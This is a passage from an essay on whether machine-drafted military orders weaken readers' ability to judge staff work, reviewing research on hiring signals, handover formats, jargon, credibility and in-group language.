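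Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website, so their study is not fully independent. They used 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023, three before the button's launch and five after, and measured tailoring by keyword overlap between the letter and the job post. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, as one would expect when employers cannot tell the two kinds apart. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool.

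It is less clear how much harm this did. Using a simulation, Galdin and Silbert estimate that without any written signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no actual change in hiring or job completion after the launch, though they call the result preliminary.

### Whether readers adjust

Employers on Freelancer.com fairly quickly began to give less weight to proposals and more to a worker's record on the site. Galdin and Silbert estimate that three extra points on a proposal's score raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40% before ChatGPT, and by about 10% once the site had its own writing button. Cui and colleagues found a larger drop among employers who had recently hired for similar work. The correlation between a worker's record and getting a reply rose by 22%.

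This counts against the worry that officers will keep trusting form after it stops being useful. Officers can notice the change, and many use these models themselves. But they may learn more slowly than employers on Freelancer.com. An employer there considers a dozen or more applications for one job, by Galdin and Silbert's estimate, and often learns within days whether the choice was good. A battalion gets a few orders from a headquarters it already knows. If the attack at Harlow fails, the battalion may blame the weather or the enemy, and if it succeeds, that may be because a company commander quietly corrected the order.

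Officers can learn without waiting for failures, though. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, the most effective feedback explained how the cues were related to the outcome. A headquarters could check a sample of its machine-drafted orders and tell its officers how many of the well-formed ones contained an unworkable plan.

Cui and colleagues point out that relying on reputation instead may favour established workers over newcomers. A new staff with no record could once make a good impression with a careful order, but its readers would now have less reason to be impressed.

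### Templates before language models

The weakest number in the invented example is the 30% of unsound human plans that came in well-formed orders. Staffs could fill in a template thoughtlessly, well before models could do it. If the figure had been 80%, good form would have raised the probability of soundness only from 60% to 63%, with a cue validity of 0.14. In that case, readers lost very little evidence of soundness when models began drafting orders.

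There is some reason to think the true figure was high. Nearly everyone who drafts an order in a headquarters already knows the five-paragraph form, so its use can help distinguish trained people from untrained ones but is little help in choosing between two trained staffs. Human staffs produced the briefings that left commanders short of analysis. They also produced the order for the corps in Iraq that contained an impossible year, although a copyist may have introduced that error. These examples do not give a rate, and without one nobody can say how strongly good form indicated good staff work.

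The hiring studies support the same conclusion. Before ChatGPT, employers paid a premium for the five tailoring criteria but no detectable premium for the four generic ones. A worker could polish one proposal and send it to everybody, so polish was poor evidence of interest in a particular job. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standardised sections that had little influence on recruiters, so these applicants got no more interviews.

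Five correct headings and a well-chosen "seize" are closer to polish than to tailoring, because an officer learns them once and uses them in every order. If officers read the way those employers did, the headings alone never impressed them much, and they would have looked at whether the battalion's order took up the brigade's purpose and dealt with the specific river and bridge.

Signs that an order was tailored to its mission are only somewhat reassuring, because tailoring became easy on Freelancer.com once a button could draft an application from the job post. A model with the brigade's order in its prompt can likewise repeat the brigade's purpose and name the right bridge. So readers who ignored headings and looked for signs of attention to the mission may have lost more useful evidence than readers who were impressed by headings.

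How much evidence readers lose when a machine drafts an order probably also depends on who used to write such orders. An instructor could once learn a lot from the form of cadets' first orders, because only some cadets had mastered it. A brigade commander whose whole staff had been through the same school could learn much less.

### What a format does besides impress

A standard format helps readers even if it is not evidence of the drafter's competence. They know where to look for the time of the attack, and an empty space under "Sustainment" shows them that nobody has planned for casualties.

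Hospitals have tested this idea on patient handovers. SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) gives a nurse or doctor a fixed order for reporting a problem. I-PASS, a longer scheme for changes of shift, covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a to-do list, what might go wrong, and a final step in which the person taking over repeats the main points. A 2014 study of I-PASS by Amy Starmer and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine covered 10,740 admissions to nine hospitals. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after the hospitals adopted the scheme.

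The hospitals also trained their doctors in communication and had senior staff observe the handovers, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the format. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, but it counted errors in patients' care, which is better evidence than ratings of how professional a handover sounded. The findings about doctors may not apply to military orders, which are longer than handovers and deal with an enemy.

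Machine-drafted orders keep some of these benefits, such as putting the time of the attack where the reader expects it. But an empty or nearly empty section used to warn the reader that the staff might have overlooked something, and a model will usually fill every section. If the staff has forgotten to plan for casualties, the order may still contain a fluent paragraph about an ambulance route that nobody has checked.

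A machine has a harder time filling in the last step of I-PASS, because the receiver has to do it aloud. Wheaton College's template has a similar step, in which patrol leaders brief the plan back to the commander. If B Company's commander has to explain how the company will get from Oak to Elm in 90 minutes, somebody in the room is likely to check the route and timing against the map.

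## What experiments show about technical language and credibility

B Company's commander can catch the impossible march by comparing the times in the order with the map, which is a content-based judgment. A cue-based judgment relies on signs such as the order's professional look or the reputation of the headquarters that sent it. Psychologists have studied the difference since the mid-20th century, but they have tested students, online volunteers and scientists reading articles, explanations and abstracts, not officers reading orders.

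### The same words under different names

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published one of the first experiments in 1951, as *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Students given the same side of a question read identical text attributed to different sources. The submarine article was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, for others.

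When the source was credible, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position, compared with about 7% when it was not. The source's name affected students' opinions even though both groups learned the facts about equally well. Four weeks later the gap had gone, because agreement with the trusted sources had faded and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown. A battalion with twelve hours to prepare an attack would have to act long before such a gap closed.

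Hovland and Weiss attributed the same texts to different sources. An officer usually knows which headquarters sent an order, so any effect of doctrinal wording would add to the effect of the officer's existing opinion of that headquarters.

Later psychologists asked when people rely on cues. In a 1981 study, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students about a plan for a compulsory final examination. The quality of the arguments mattered most to students who believed the exam would start the next year and apply to them. Those who thought it was ten years off gave more weight to whether an expert body had proposed it. A company commander about to lead the march is in the position of the students facing the exam, but a strong motive to check the order only helps a commander who also has the time and knowledge to do so.

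### Trappings that impressed readers

Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant neuroscience in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They described findings from psychology and followed each with either a good explanation or a bad one, which mostly restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or regions, which added nothing to the logic.

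Among 81 ordinary adults, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations from clearly unsatisfying to roughly neutral and had little effect on ratings of good ones. It also swayed 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. It did not sway 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. The student group is small, but its result is the most worrying because those students had learned enough to recognise the vocabulary but not enough to see that it added nothing. The same could be true of a lieutenant halfway through a staff course.

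For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the abstracts of two published papers, and added a sentence containing a meaningless equation to one of them. Readers with degrees in fields such as the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract higher if it had the equation, but readers trained in mathematics, natural science or technology did not. Since all the participants had postgraduate degrees, the protection apparently came from familiarity with equations rather than general education.

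The most famous case provides the weakest evidence. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr Myron L. Fox", an authority on game theory in medical education, and coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions. Three audiences totalling 55 people, many of them psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, rated him favourably.

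Nobody gave a comparison lecture, so we cannot know how Fox would have scored with nonsense in plain language, or with a lecture that made sense. He was also warm and funny, and the hosts introduced him with an impressive list of false credentials. The technical language could have contributed a lot to the ratings or nothing. When Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the study in 2014 and asked students directly about learning, they said they had enjoyed the lecture but had not learned much from it. A written order lacks a lecturer's charm, and its readers are professionals in the subject, unlike Fox's audiences.

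More recently, Littrell (2026), in *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, studied which readers are easily impressed by office language. People rated corporate-style statements for "business savvy" on a five-point scale. Some statements were real quotations from business leaders, and an algorithm had assembled the others from buzzwords, according to PsyPost's *New study finds link between receptivity to corporate bullshit and weaker leadership*. Across four studies with 1,018 people, those who rated such statements as more savvy tended to do worse on a test of workplace decisions. The link held after Littrell controlled for job satisfaction and trust in supervisors, and he found it again in a more educated corporate sample, according to Insurance Business' *‘Corporate Bull----’*.

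These studies compare people rather than wordings. They included no plain version of the statements, so they cannot show how much the buzzwords added. Littrell also told Fortune (2026) that he distinguishes empty corporate language from ordinary professional jargon, which people need for their work. Most doctrinal language is the useful kind. "Fix", for example, has a definition, so a company commander can ask whether the company can do it.

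### Wording that put readers off

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer gave Stanford students personal statements from applicants to a graduate programme in literature. For the most complex version, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students were less willing to admit the applicant as the words got longer. In another experiment, readers rated the writer of a sociology dissertation as more intelligent after he simplified its abstract.

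Franziska Thon and Regina Jucks found in 2017 that lay readers also judged online health information less credible if it used medical jargon. Experiments with 650 adults on topics from science and politics had similar results. Hillary Shulman, who led those experiments, told Ohio State University that readers struggling with jargon start to argue against the text, and that easier wording persuades them more (Social Science Space, *Jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought*, 2020).

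Jargon may count against a message because readers do not understand the words. Bullock et al. (2019) added that jargon also makes reading feel difficult, which leads readers to judge the message less favorably. Either way, the effect should be small for an officer reading an order. An infantry captain can read "seize" with no more effort than "capture", and probably less, because the captain does not have to wonder what the writer meant.

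The studies in which jargon lowered ratings are a poor guide to how officers would react, because their readers found the words strange or needless. The studies in which it raised ratings are no better, because in most of them the readers were also unfamiliar with the technical material, and it did not impress the people who knew it best.

### When jargon covers a gap

In the favourable studies, researchers often added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were. In the unfavourable studies, they tended to replace plain words with jargon in fairly complete texts and ask how easy the texts were to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, separated these differences in nine experiments with 6,698 online participants.

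One question in the study was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular explanation stated, without giving a mechanism, that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate and that this leads to cancer. For a second version, the researchers added a jargon phrase about changing "base excision repair", a way that cells mend their DNA. In a third version, they replaced plain words with the jargon to keep the length about the same. Other groups of participants rated partial or complete explanations of the same events.

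These are the ratings for satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Plain words | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Partial | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Complete | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Adding it to partial or complete explanations had no detectable effect on satisfaction, and replacing plain words with it made them less satisfying. Participants also found most of the jargon versions harder to understand. These included the circular version in which jargon replaced plain words, even though participants found it more satisfying than the plain text.

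Adding jargon to a circular explanation closed a little over 40% of the gap between its rating and that of a complete explanation in plain words. It still scored below a partial explanation without jargon. The comparison is rough because different people rated each row of the table, but technical wording evidently did not make people rate a bad explanation as highly as a good one.

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and then assume the jargon fills it. To test this, they asked another 1,014 people how many gaps each explanation had. Added jargon made people see fewer gaps in the circular explanations, and this accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. The effect persisted when they replaced real terms with invented ones such as "dryholysis", so people could not have been learning anything from the words.

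Jargon also made people think the writer had more expertise, whether the explanation was complete or circular. Readers could therefore respect a writer more because of wording that did not improve the explanation. If officers respond the same way, doctrinal wording might improve a staff's reputation even when it does not raise the marks for a particular order, and a reader who trusts the staff may check the next order less closely.

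A staff estimate can be circular too. Here are two invented sentences from one:

> Version C: Course of action 1 is feasible because the force can carry it out with the means available.
>
> Version D: Course of action 1 is feasible because the main effort can mass effects at the decisive point with the means available.

Neither version C nor version D gives a reason. C repeats the Army's definition of "feasible", and D does the same with more doctrine. An online volunteer might well take massing effects at the decisive point to be the missing reason. An officer who knows the phrase can ask which effects, and where the point is. The volunteers in the experiments could not ask such questions about base excision repair, because they did not know what it was. Cruz and Lombrozo expect a more informed or sceptical audience to react differently.

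The march in version B has a different kind of fault. Its departure time is given but wrong, so a reader who looks for gaps will not find one. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon might also compensate for faults such as weak evidence, but they did not test that or wrong numbers. Their result therefore applies more easily to the reasoning in a staff estimate than to the timings in an order.

### Making the reader explain

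The same researchers found two ways to reduce the effect of jargon. They asked 512 people to read circular explanations, rate them, write their own explanations of the same events, and then rate the originals again. Added jargon raised satisfaction by about 1.1 points before the writing and about half a point afterwards. They asked a separate group a question that only a complete explanation could answer, and jargon's average advantage fell from about one point to half a point.

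This supports the practice of having a patrol leader or company commander brief the plan back. It also suggests that the practice may fail when the brief-back repeats the plan's jargon, because the repetition can make it seem better. Only about 22% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon still contained any. Cruz and Lombrozo showed some of the written explanations to 421 new readers, who rated those that kept jargon almost a point higher for quality than those by people who had read a plain version. The new readers saw no clear advantage in explanations by people who had read jargon but left it out.

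People who kept the jargon may have been better at explaining in general, so the wording may not be the only reason their explanations did well. But a company commander who briefs the plan back in the order's phrases could satisfy the battalion without having understood it. When people had read the jargon but left it out of their own explanations, their predictions of how good those explanations would be showed no clear relation to new readers' ratings until they had written them. A battalion commander would learn more by asking for the plan in everyday words or asking how long the walk to Elm takes.

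Even in an experiment, half a point of the advantage remained after people had tried, and often failed, to explain the event themselves.

### How much knowledge protects a reader

Irrelevant neuroscience did not sway the experts in Weisberg's study, nor did the equation sway the scientists in Eriksson's. A study of a different feature of technical prose gives some idea of whether people who resist such effects in one field also resist them in another.

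Scientists often report results as sweeping statements, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which leave out how many people the result applies to. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine articles and wrote each one as a sweeping statement, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On five-point scales, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied.

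Psychologists and biomedical researchers found the sweeping statements less credible than laypeople did, by 0.22 and 0.24 of a point, and thought they applied less widely. Other scientists, such as engineers and natural scientists, did not differ detectably from laypeople on either question. Peters and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the field, not an advanced degree alone, makes readers vigilant.

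If expertise doesn't carry over to other fields, that is a problem for a headquarters, where an infantry major may have to judge an estimate about fuel. But the study included only 20 scientists from outside psychology, and the researchers had calculated that they needed 33 in each group. These scientists' credibility ratings were 0.12 below the laypeople's, about half the difference for psychologists, with a margin of error of roughly 0.23 either way. That range includes both no difference and the full difference seen in psychologists. Eriksson's results are better evidence that expertise stays in its own field, though his readers were judging an equation in a social-science abstract.

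Peters and colleagues also considered the more charitable possibility that experts read sweeping statements as carrying unwritten qualifications that everyone in the field understands. Officers plausibly do this with orders, since an experienced company commander knows that "not later than 0530" depends on the road. If the researchers who took part had read the conclusions this way, they should have judged the sweeping and qualified versions much alike. But psychologists distinguished between the versions more sharply than laypeople did when judging how widely a result applied, and so did biomedical researchers when comparing sweeping statements with past-tense ones. They seem to have taken the wording literally and disliked it.

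It is unclear whether officers would do the same. A scientist can criticize a claim as too broad, but an order is supposed to be firm, so a commander who marked one down for firmness would be objecting to something the format requires.

The specialists' lower ratings do not prove better judgment either, because all 18 conclusions came from leading journals and the researchers did not mix in false ones. A reader can be harder to please without being better at telling sound claims from unsound ones. Weisberg's study is more useful on this point because her experts distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

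Peters and colleagues gave the same statements to two language models, and both rated them more credible than any group of people did. For the sweeping statements, ChatGPT-5's ratings were 1.05 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.69 points higher. DeepSeek often cited related findings to support its ratings, so some of the difference may have been justified. A staff that uses a model to review a draft still has reason to compare its ratings with a human specialist's.

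### Whether the reader expects the jargon

The two sets of studies might also differ in whether the wording surprised readers. An application for a literature course doesn't need words from a thesaurus, but an officer expects to find "seize" in the mission sentence of an order. Readers may not penalize wording they expect in a document the way Oppenheimer found they penalize long words.

Another of his experiments gives this some indirect support. He printed a text with too little toner, so it was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the writer. Readers did not hold the difficulty against the writer, and if anything they overcorrected in the writer's favour. An officer may likewise excuse the stiffness of an order because the Army requires it. But faint print is very different from doctrinal vocabulary, and none of these experiments varied whether readers expected the jargon.

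Expectation cannot be the whole explanation. Corporate language is normal in a company, but Littrell found that people there still differed in how much it impressed them.

Officers expect orders to use doctrinal language, which also makes a difference in ratings harder to interpret. An officer might mark down a plain-language order for being in the wrong form. If the doctrinal version then scored higher, the doctrinal language could have impressed the officer, or its absence from the other version could have been irritating. Only the first effect would make an officer trust an unsound plan more than its content deserves.

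Of the three candidates, a gap in the explanation has the best support, because Cruz and Lombrozo varied how complete the explanations were and found that the effect of jargon changed as a result. The evidence for the reader's knowledge comes from comparing groups of people who also differ in other ways, but it is consistent across neuroscience, equations and sweeping claims. Together, these findings suggest that jargon is most likely to mislead an officer when an estimate leaves out a reason that belongs to somebody else's speciality.

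### Fluent machine text with mistakes in it

A language model can easily add technical wording, and in one study of legal advice such wording did not seem to put readers off. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 288 laypeople were shown advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. Readers were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice when they did not know the source, but about equally willing to act on either when they did. When asked to tell the two apart, they did somewhat better than chance.

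ChatGPT's answers used more complex language than the lawyers', but fewer words. The two sets of answers also gave different advice, so the study did not isolate the effect of complex language. Readers may have preferred ChatGPT's answers for their brevity or their recommendations, and they had no legal training with which to check the advice.

Wu and Aji (2023) used planted mistakes in *Style Over Substance*, an older experiment with models that are now long out of date. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways. Some answers were correct and well written, some were well written but contained false statements, and some were correct but full of an English learner's grammatical mistakes. Where GPT-4 had not made the mistakes they wanted, the researchers edited the answers by hand.

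Judges then compared pairs of answers to the same question and picked the better one or called a tie. Crowd workers, 377 in all, made most of the human judgments. Another 20 people, whom the paper calls "experts", judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs. They all had a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not necessarily any knowledge of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, served as machine judges.

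Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. Converting the gaps back gives the share of contests that the correct answer should win, with a tie counting as half:

| Judges | Correct answer against one with a small error | Correct answer against one with several serious errors | Correct but ungrammatical answer against a fluent one with several serious errors |
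|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 52% | 59% | 49% |
| People with master's degrees | 54% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 97% | 37% |
| Claude-1 | 58% | 88% | 39% |

The serious errors were obvious. For example, an answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a blend of yoga and flute-playing called "Floga". Crowd workers preferred the correct answer only 59% of the time. When the correct answer had bad grammar, they were just as likely to choose the one with serious errors.

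The people with master's degrees usually chose the true answer, even when it was badly written. Both models preferred fluent false answers to ungrammatical true ones, although they were the most accurate judges when both answers were fluent. The paper's general finding that judges rate false answers more favorably than ungrammatical ones therefore fits the models but not the better-educated human judges. The figures for those human judges come from a small sample, with each kind of answer appearing in as few as 28 comparisons, and could easily be off by several points.

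The results for small errors are the most relevant to the march in version B. These errors were mainly invented names and incorrect numbers, and no group of judges penalized them much. Even the degree-holders chose the fully correct answer only slightly more often than chance. A wrong number in an answer about stress may deserve a light penalty, but one wrong digit in a departure time can leave A Company alone at the bridge, which gives an officer a reason to look for such errors that the judges did not have.

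Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, its ratings implied that the correct but ungrammatical answer would beat the fluent but wrong one 78% of the time, up from 37%. Crowd workers did not improve, and gave short correct answers and short, badly wrong ones almost the same accuracy ratings. Telling readers to judge language and content separately will not help much if they do not check the content.

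Grammar is also a crude proxy for doctrinal language. Machine-drafted orders will seldom contain broken English, and officers are more likely to choose between two fluent drafts or to have only one draft.

### Specialists reading machine-written abstracts

A newer experiment, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), recruited 69 readers who knew the field. All had experience of machine learning, and most held or were working towards a doctorate. The researchers chose 150 peer-reviewed papers from before the release of ChatGPT, so people had almost certainly written the original abstracts. They then had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, make two more versions of each abstract, one by editing the original and the other by writing a new abstract from the rest of the paper.

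Specialists write both abstracts and staff estimates in standard forms for other specialists, and busy readers use them to decide how much of the underlying work to trust.

Some participants had to guess who had written each abstract, and they did no better than chance. They identified three of the 33 abstracts that the model had written entirely. Two participants inferred the writer's qualities from the text and guessed wrong. One credited a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem", and the other took the missing results in a human-written abstract as a sign of a machine.

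Readers who did not know the source trusted all three versions of the abstracts about equally. Their average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, were 0.51 for the machine-written abstracts, 0.38 for the human ones and 0.28 for the edited ones, and none was clearly different from neutral. Readers who knew the source trusted all three more, rating the edited and human abstracts at about 0.8 and the machine-written ones at 0.54. They also rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, but the differences in clarity could have been due to chance.

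Such readers are a better match for officers than crowd workers are. Officers probably couldn't spot machine-written orders either, since modern models are much better than Llama 3.1 8B. But the experiment did not test whether fluent wording keeps readers from noticing bad work, because the papers had all passed peer review and Akpinar and colleagues did not plant any errors. A reader who trusted a machine-written abstract may therefore have been right to. The participant who admired the well-educated researcher might still have noticed a wrong number if the results had contained one.

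## Whether sounding like a member of the profession earns trust

The participant who credited a machine-written abstract to a well-educated researcher inferred from the correct use of the field's terms that the writer probably knew the field. An officer reading an order can also infer that the writer belongs to the profession. Whoever wrote "B Company fixes the enemy platoon" sounds like someone who took the same courses and carried the same equipment as the officer.

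In-group language is wording that marks the writer as a member of the reader's own group. It supports two inferences, that the writer belongs to the profession and that the writer knows the subject, but one can be true without the other. A civilian engineer may know far more about bridges than the battalion does and still write "capture" where the Army says "seize", while a new lieutenant can get every term right without ever having seen a river crossing. An officer who believes the lieutenant over the engineer about the bridge at Harlow is judging knowledge by membership.

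### Groups and ways of speaking

Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s, partly to explain why people favour their own group even when an experimenter has just formed it on trivial grounds. They proposed that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. Turner later added that people expect to agree with fellow members about matters that concern the group, so they treat a fellow member's opinion as evidence about the world.

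The psychologist Howard Giles began communication accommodation theory in the same decade. It describes how speakers often move towards a listener's accent, vocabulary or language, and how listeners tend to like them for it. In a 1973 study by Giles, Donald Taylor and Richard Bourhis, English-speaking Canadians thought better of a French Canadian speaker the more effort they believed he had made to accommodate them. A 1976 follow-up found that listeners responded more warmly if they thought the speaker wanted to bridge the gap than if they thought circumstances had forced him to.

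On that account, doctrinal wording should earn an officer little goodwill, because the Army makes everybody write orders that way. It should earn a model even less, since the model has made no effort for anyone's sake. The Canadians were also hearing someone cross a language divide, but within one army, in-group language mostly confirms what a company commander already knows from the address on the order, that the battalion's staff are soldiers. Readers could learn more from it in a coalition headquarters, or where civilians and contractors do some of the drafting.

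### Whether people check what their own side writes

An officer who feels that the writer is a fellow professional might accept the order on sight and miss the impossible march in version B, or might think the order worth reading properly and catch it.

Diane Mackie, Leila Worth and Arlene Asuncion tested these possibilities in two experiments, published in 1990 as *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages*. Students read a message that they believed came from a student at either their own university or another one. Some got strong arguments and others got weak ones. If readers ignore the content, strong and weak arguments should persuade them equally, so the difference in how well the two persuade shows how closely people read.

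In the first experiment, strong arguments from the students' own side persuaded them more than weak ones did, so they had evidently read the message and judged it. Arguments from the other university persuaded hardly anyone, whether strong or weak. The second experiment also varied whether the issue mattered to the students' own group. The result was the same when it did, but when it did not, students accepted their own side's position whether the arguments were strong or weak.

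So people read a fellow member's message more closely when its subject mattered to the group, and otherwise accepted it on sight. The company commander who has to make the march cares a great deal about the attack on the bridge, and in-group wording might even help that reader find the fault. An infantry officer skimming a routine personnel estimate is more like the students who had no stake in the issue. The first experiment also points to an error that people who worry about polished orders seldom mention. A civilian engineer may correctly warn that the bridge cannot carry armoured vehicles, and officers may ignore the warning because it does not sound like one of theirs.

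Mackie and two other colleagues followed this up in 1992 by varying when readers learned the group's position. Readers who knew it beforehand tended to adopt it without weighing the arguments, while those who learned it later paid more attention to the arguments. An order gives the mission before the execution paragraph, so readers know what the commander has decided before they reach the march. That could discourage scrutiny, although soldiers have to carry out the decision whether or not the text persuades them.

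Trust can make readers check a source less carefully, even when they have good reason to trust it. Petty, Fleming and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which a source took a position that readers did not expect from it. The readers trusted the source more, and then distinguished less between its strong and weak arguments. Similarly, a commander may trust a logistics section more when it openly reports its own fuel shortage, and check its other figures less carefully.

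A reader who expects to discuss a text has a reason to concentrate on its content. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), people who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the communicator. People who expected to discuss something else were influenced by whether they liked the communicator, but not by the number of arguments. This also supports using the brief-back, because a company commander who knows that the battalion commander will ask about the route has a reason to look at it beforehand. However, readers can respond to the number of arguments without testing them, and a longer order is not necessarily sounder.

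Close reading may not be enough if group membership changes what people think they are reading. In *Party over policy*, a set of four studies, people's views of a welfare policy depended almost entirely on which party they were told supported it, even when they thought about the policy carefully. One study traced this partly to their assumptions about what the policy would do. People also denied that their party had influenced them, but believed that it influenced others. Similarly, a commander might read "leaves Assembly Area Oak at 0400", notice that the time looks tight, and assume that someone on the staff has arranged trucks.

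The political scientist John Bullock later found a weaker effect. In two experiments published in 2011, people who had real information about a policy gave it at least as much weight as their party's position, and the party cue did not stop them thinking about the policy. Party loyalty is also probably stronger than loyalty between a battalion and its brigade, because parties have opponents. More importantly, readers in all these experiments were told which group the writer belonged to and did not have to infer it from the wording. The experiments therefore tested whether known membership affects trust, but not whether doctrinal vocabulary makes a writer seem like a member.

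### Naval officers and the plain memo

James Suchan of the Naval Postgraduate School and his colleague Colucci came closer to the question in 1989, because their readers were officers and they varied the wording. They gave 262 naval officers a memo in either a bureaucratic style or a "high-impact" style, which put the main point first and used short, active sentences. Those who read the high-impact version took 17% to 23% less time, understood the memo better and felt less need to reread it.

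If a battalion's order takes half an hour to read, cutting that time by a fifth saves six minutes, which is more than enough to work out how long it takes to cover 12 km at 4 km an hour.

The experiment is less informative about trust. As Suchan and Dulek (1998) point out in *From Text to Context*, Suchan and Colucci measured comprehension by how much information the officers could recall. An officer could recall "0400" without noticing that the time is too late. The reading times and recall scores also cannot establish how officers regarded the writer, though Suchan and Colucci gave a conference paper in 1987 on naval officers' perceptions of the two styles.

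A bureaucratic memo also differs from a doctrinal order. The naval experiment varied general writing style, not defined terms such as "seize". An order can keep every defined term and still use short sentences, like the mission sentence for Harlow.

Army manuals are often hard to read. Army Times' *Kill the zombies* (2024) reported reading-ease scores, on a scale from 1 to 100 where higher is easier, of 9.3 for the thesis of Field Manual 3-0 and 14.9 for Army Doctrinal Publication 6-0. An article on the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, scored 50.6. A model that imitates these manuals will copy their dense prose along with their useful terms.

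The Army has officially wanted plainer writing for decades, and in 1986 it issued a pamphlet on effective writing for its leaders. In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes doctrine, says he wants manuals simple enough for a high-school student and uses models to simplify drafts to that level. Officers may therefore disagree about what a competent colleague sounds like, since a heavy sentence that one officer finds properly military may strike another as bureaucratic.

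### Familiar paragraphs and unfamiliar ones

In *Investigative Report Writing*, Suchan (1989) also studied how Defense Department adjudicators use standard wording when they read investigators' reports and decide who gets a security clearance. Suchan examined about 120 reports, interviewed 12 adjudicators and observed six of them handling cases.

The investigators had standard paragraphs for routine findings and changed only the names, dates and other details. Adjudicators recognised these paragraphs at once, skimmed them and looked for anything damaging, which they read word by word. The standard wording had come to mean that there was nothing of concern. In reports written by people, it was presumably a fairly reliable sign, because an investigator with something serious to report had to abandon the standard paragraph.

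A model can report an unusual fact without abandoning standard wording, and version B describes the march this way. An officer could skim the description, as the adjudicators skimmed boilerplate, without trusting the writer or even thinking about them. The officer only has to believe that standard wording means standard content. Of the ways doctrinal form might hide a mistake, this one has some of the best support from actual defence work, though that support comes from a small field study with no comparison group.

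Writing important passages in a fresh style may not lead to better decisions. Suchan's report called for experiments on whether better writing would improve decisions, and Suchan (1998), *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making*, describes one at a medium-sized federal agency. Some employees evaluated reports in the agency's usual bureaucratic style, and others evaluated the same reports in a plainer, "high-impact" style. The plainer reports did not produce significantly better decisions. Readers found their style abnormal, which distracted them from the content.

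Suchan and Dulek (1990), in *A Reassessment of Clarity in Written Managerial Communications*, had already argued that an organisation's language customs affect which writing its members consider effective. The 1998 result fits that view. Although familiar wording can let readers skim past a problem, they may think about the wording instead if it is unfamiliar. Keeping an order's format and marking the entries that need checking would probably be safer than rewriting the whole order in a new voice.

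Shared vocabulary did not guarantee shared understanding either. Two adjudicators in Suchan's field study had cases with nearly identical money troubles. One took words such as "bankruptcy" as signs that the subject was irresponsible and dishonest, and meant to recommend refusal. The other, whose case was somewhat worse, thought the subject had been unlucky. Readers of an order could likewise differ over any word that doctrine does not define.

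### The official voice

Law has a professional register too, and researchers have tested why people write in it and what professionals think of it. For *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), Eric Martinez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson ran two experiments with a total of 286 people. Participants wrote laws against offences such as drunk driving, as well as other texts on the same subjects, such as stories about the crimes. Legalese often puts a long definition between a subject and its verb. Participants used such structures much more in the laws than in the other texts.

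Martinez and colleagues compare legalese to a magic spell, whose odd wording marks it as having special power. They also tested another explanation, that laws become convoluted because people keep inserting conditions into existing drafts. They compared people who edited a text with people who wrote it from scratch and found no evidence for this. In the second experiment, people wrote more simply when they explained a law to a visitor from another country than when they drafted the law itself.

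These were ordinary people, so the official voice cannot have been good evidence of legal training even before language models. Someone with no staff college training could probably also produce a stiff, commanding tone. Using the military term "fix" correctly is harder because it requires knowing the definition, so it was a better sign of membership in the profession until models learned it too.

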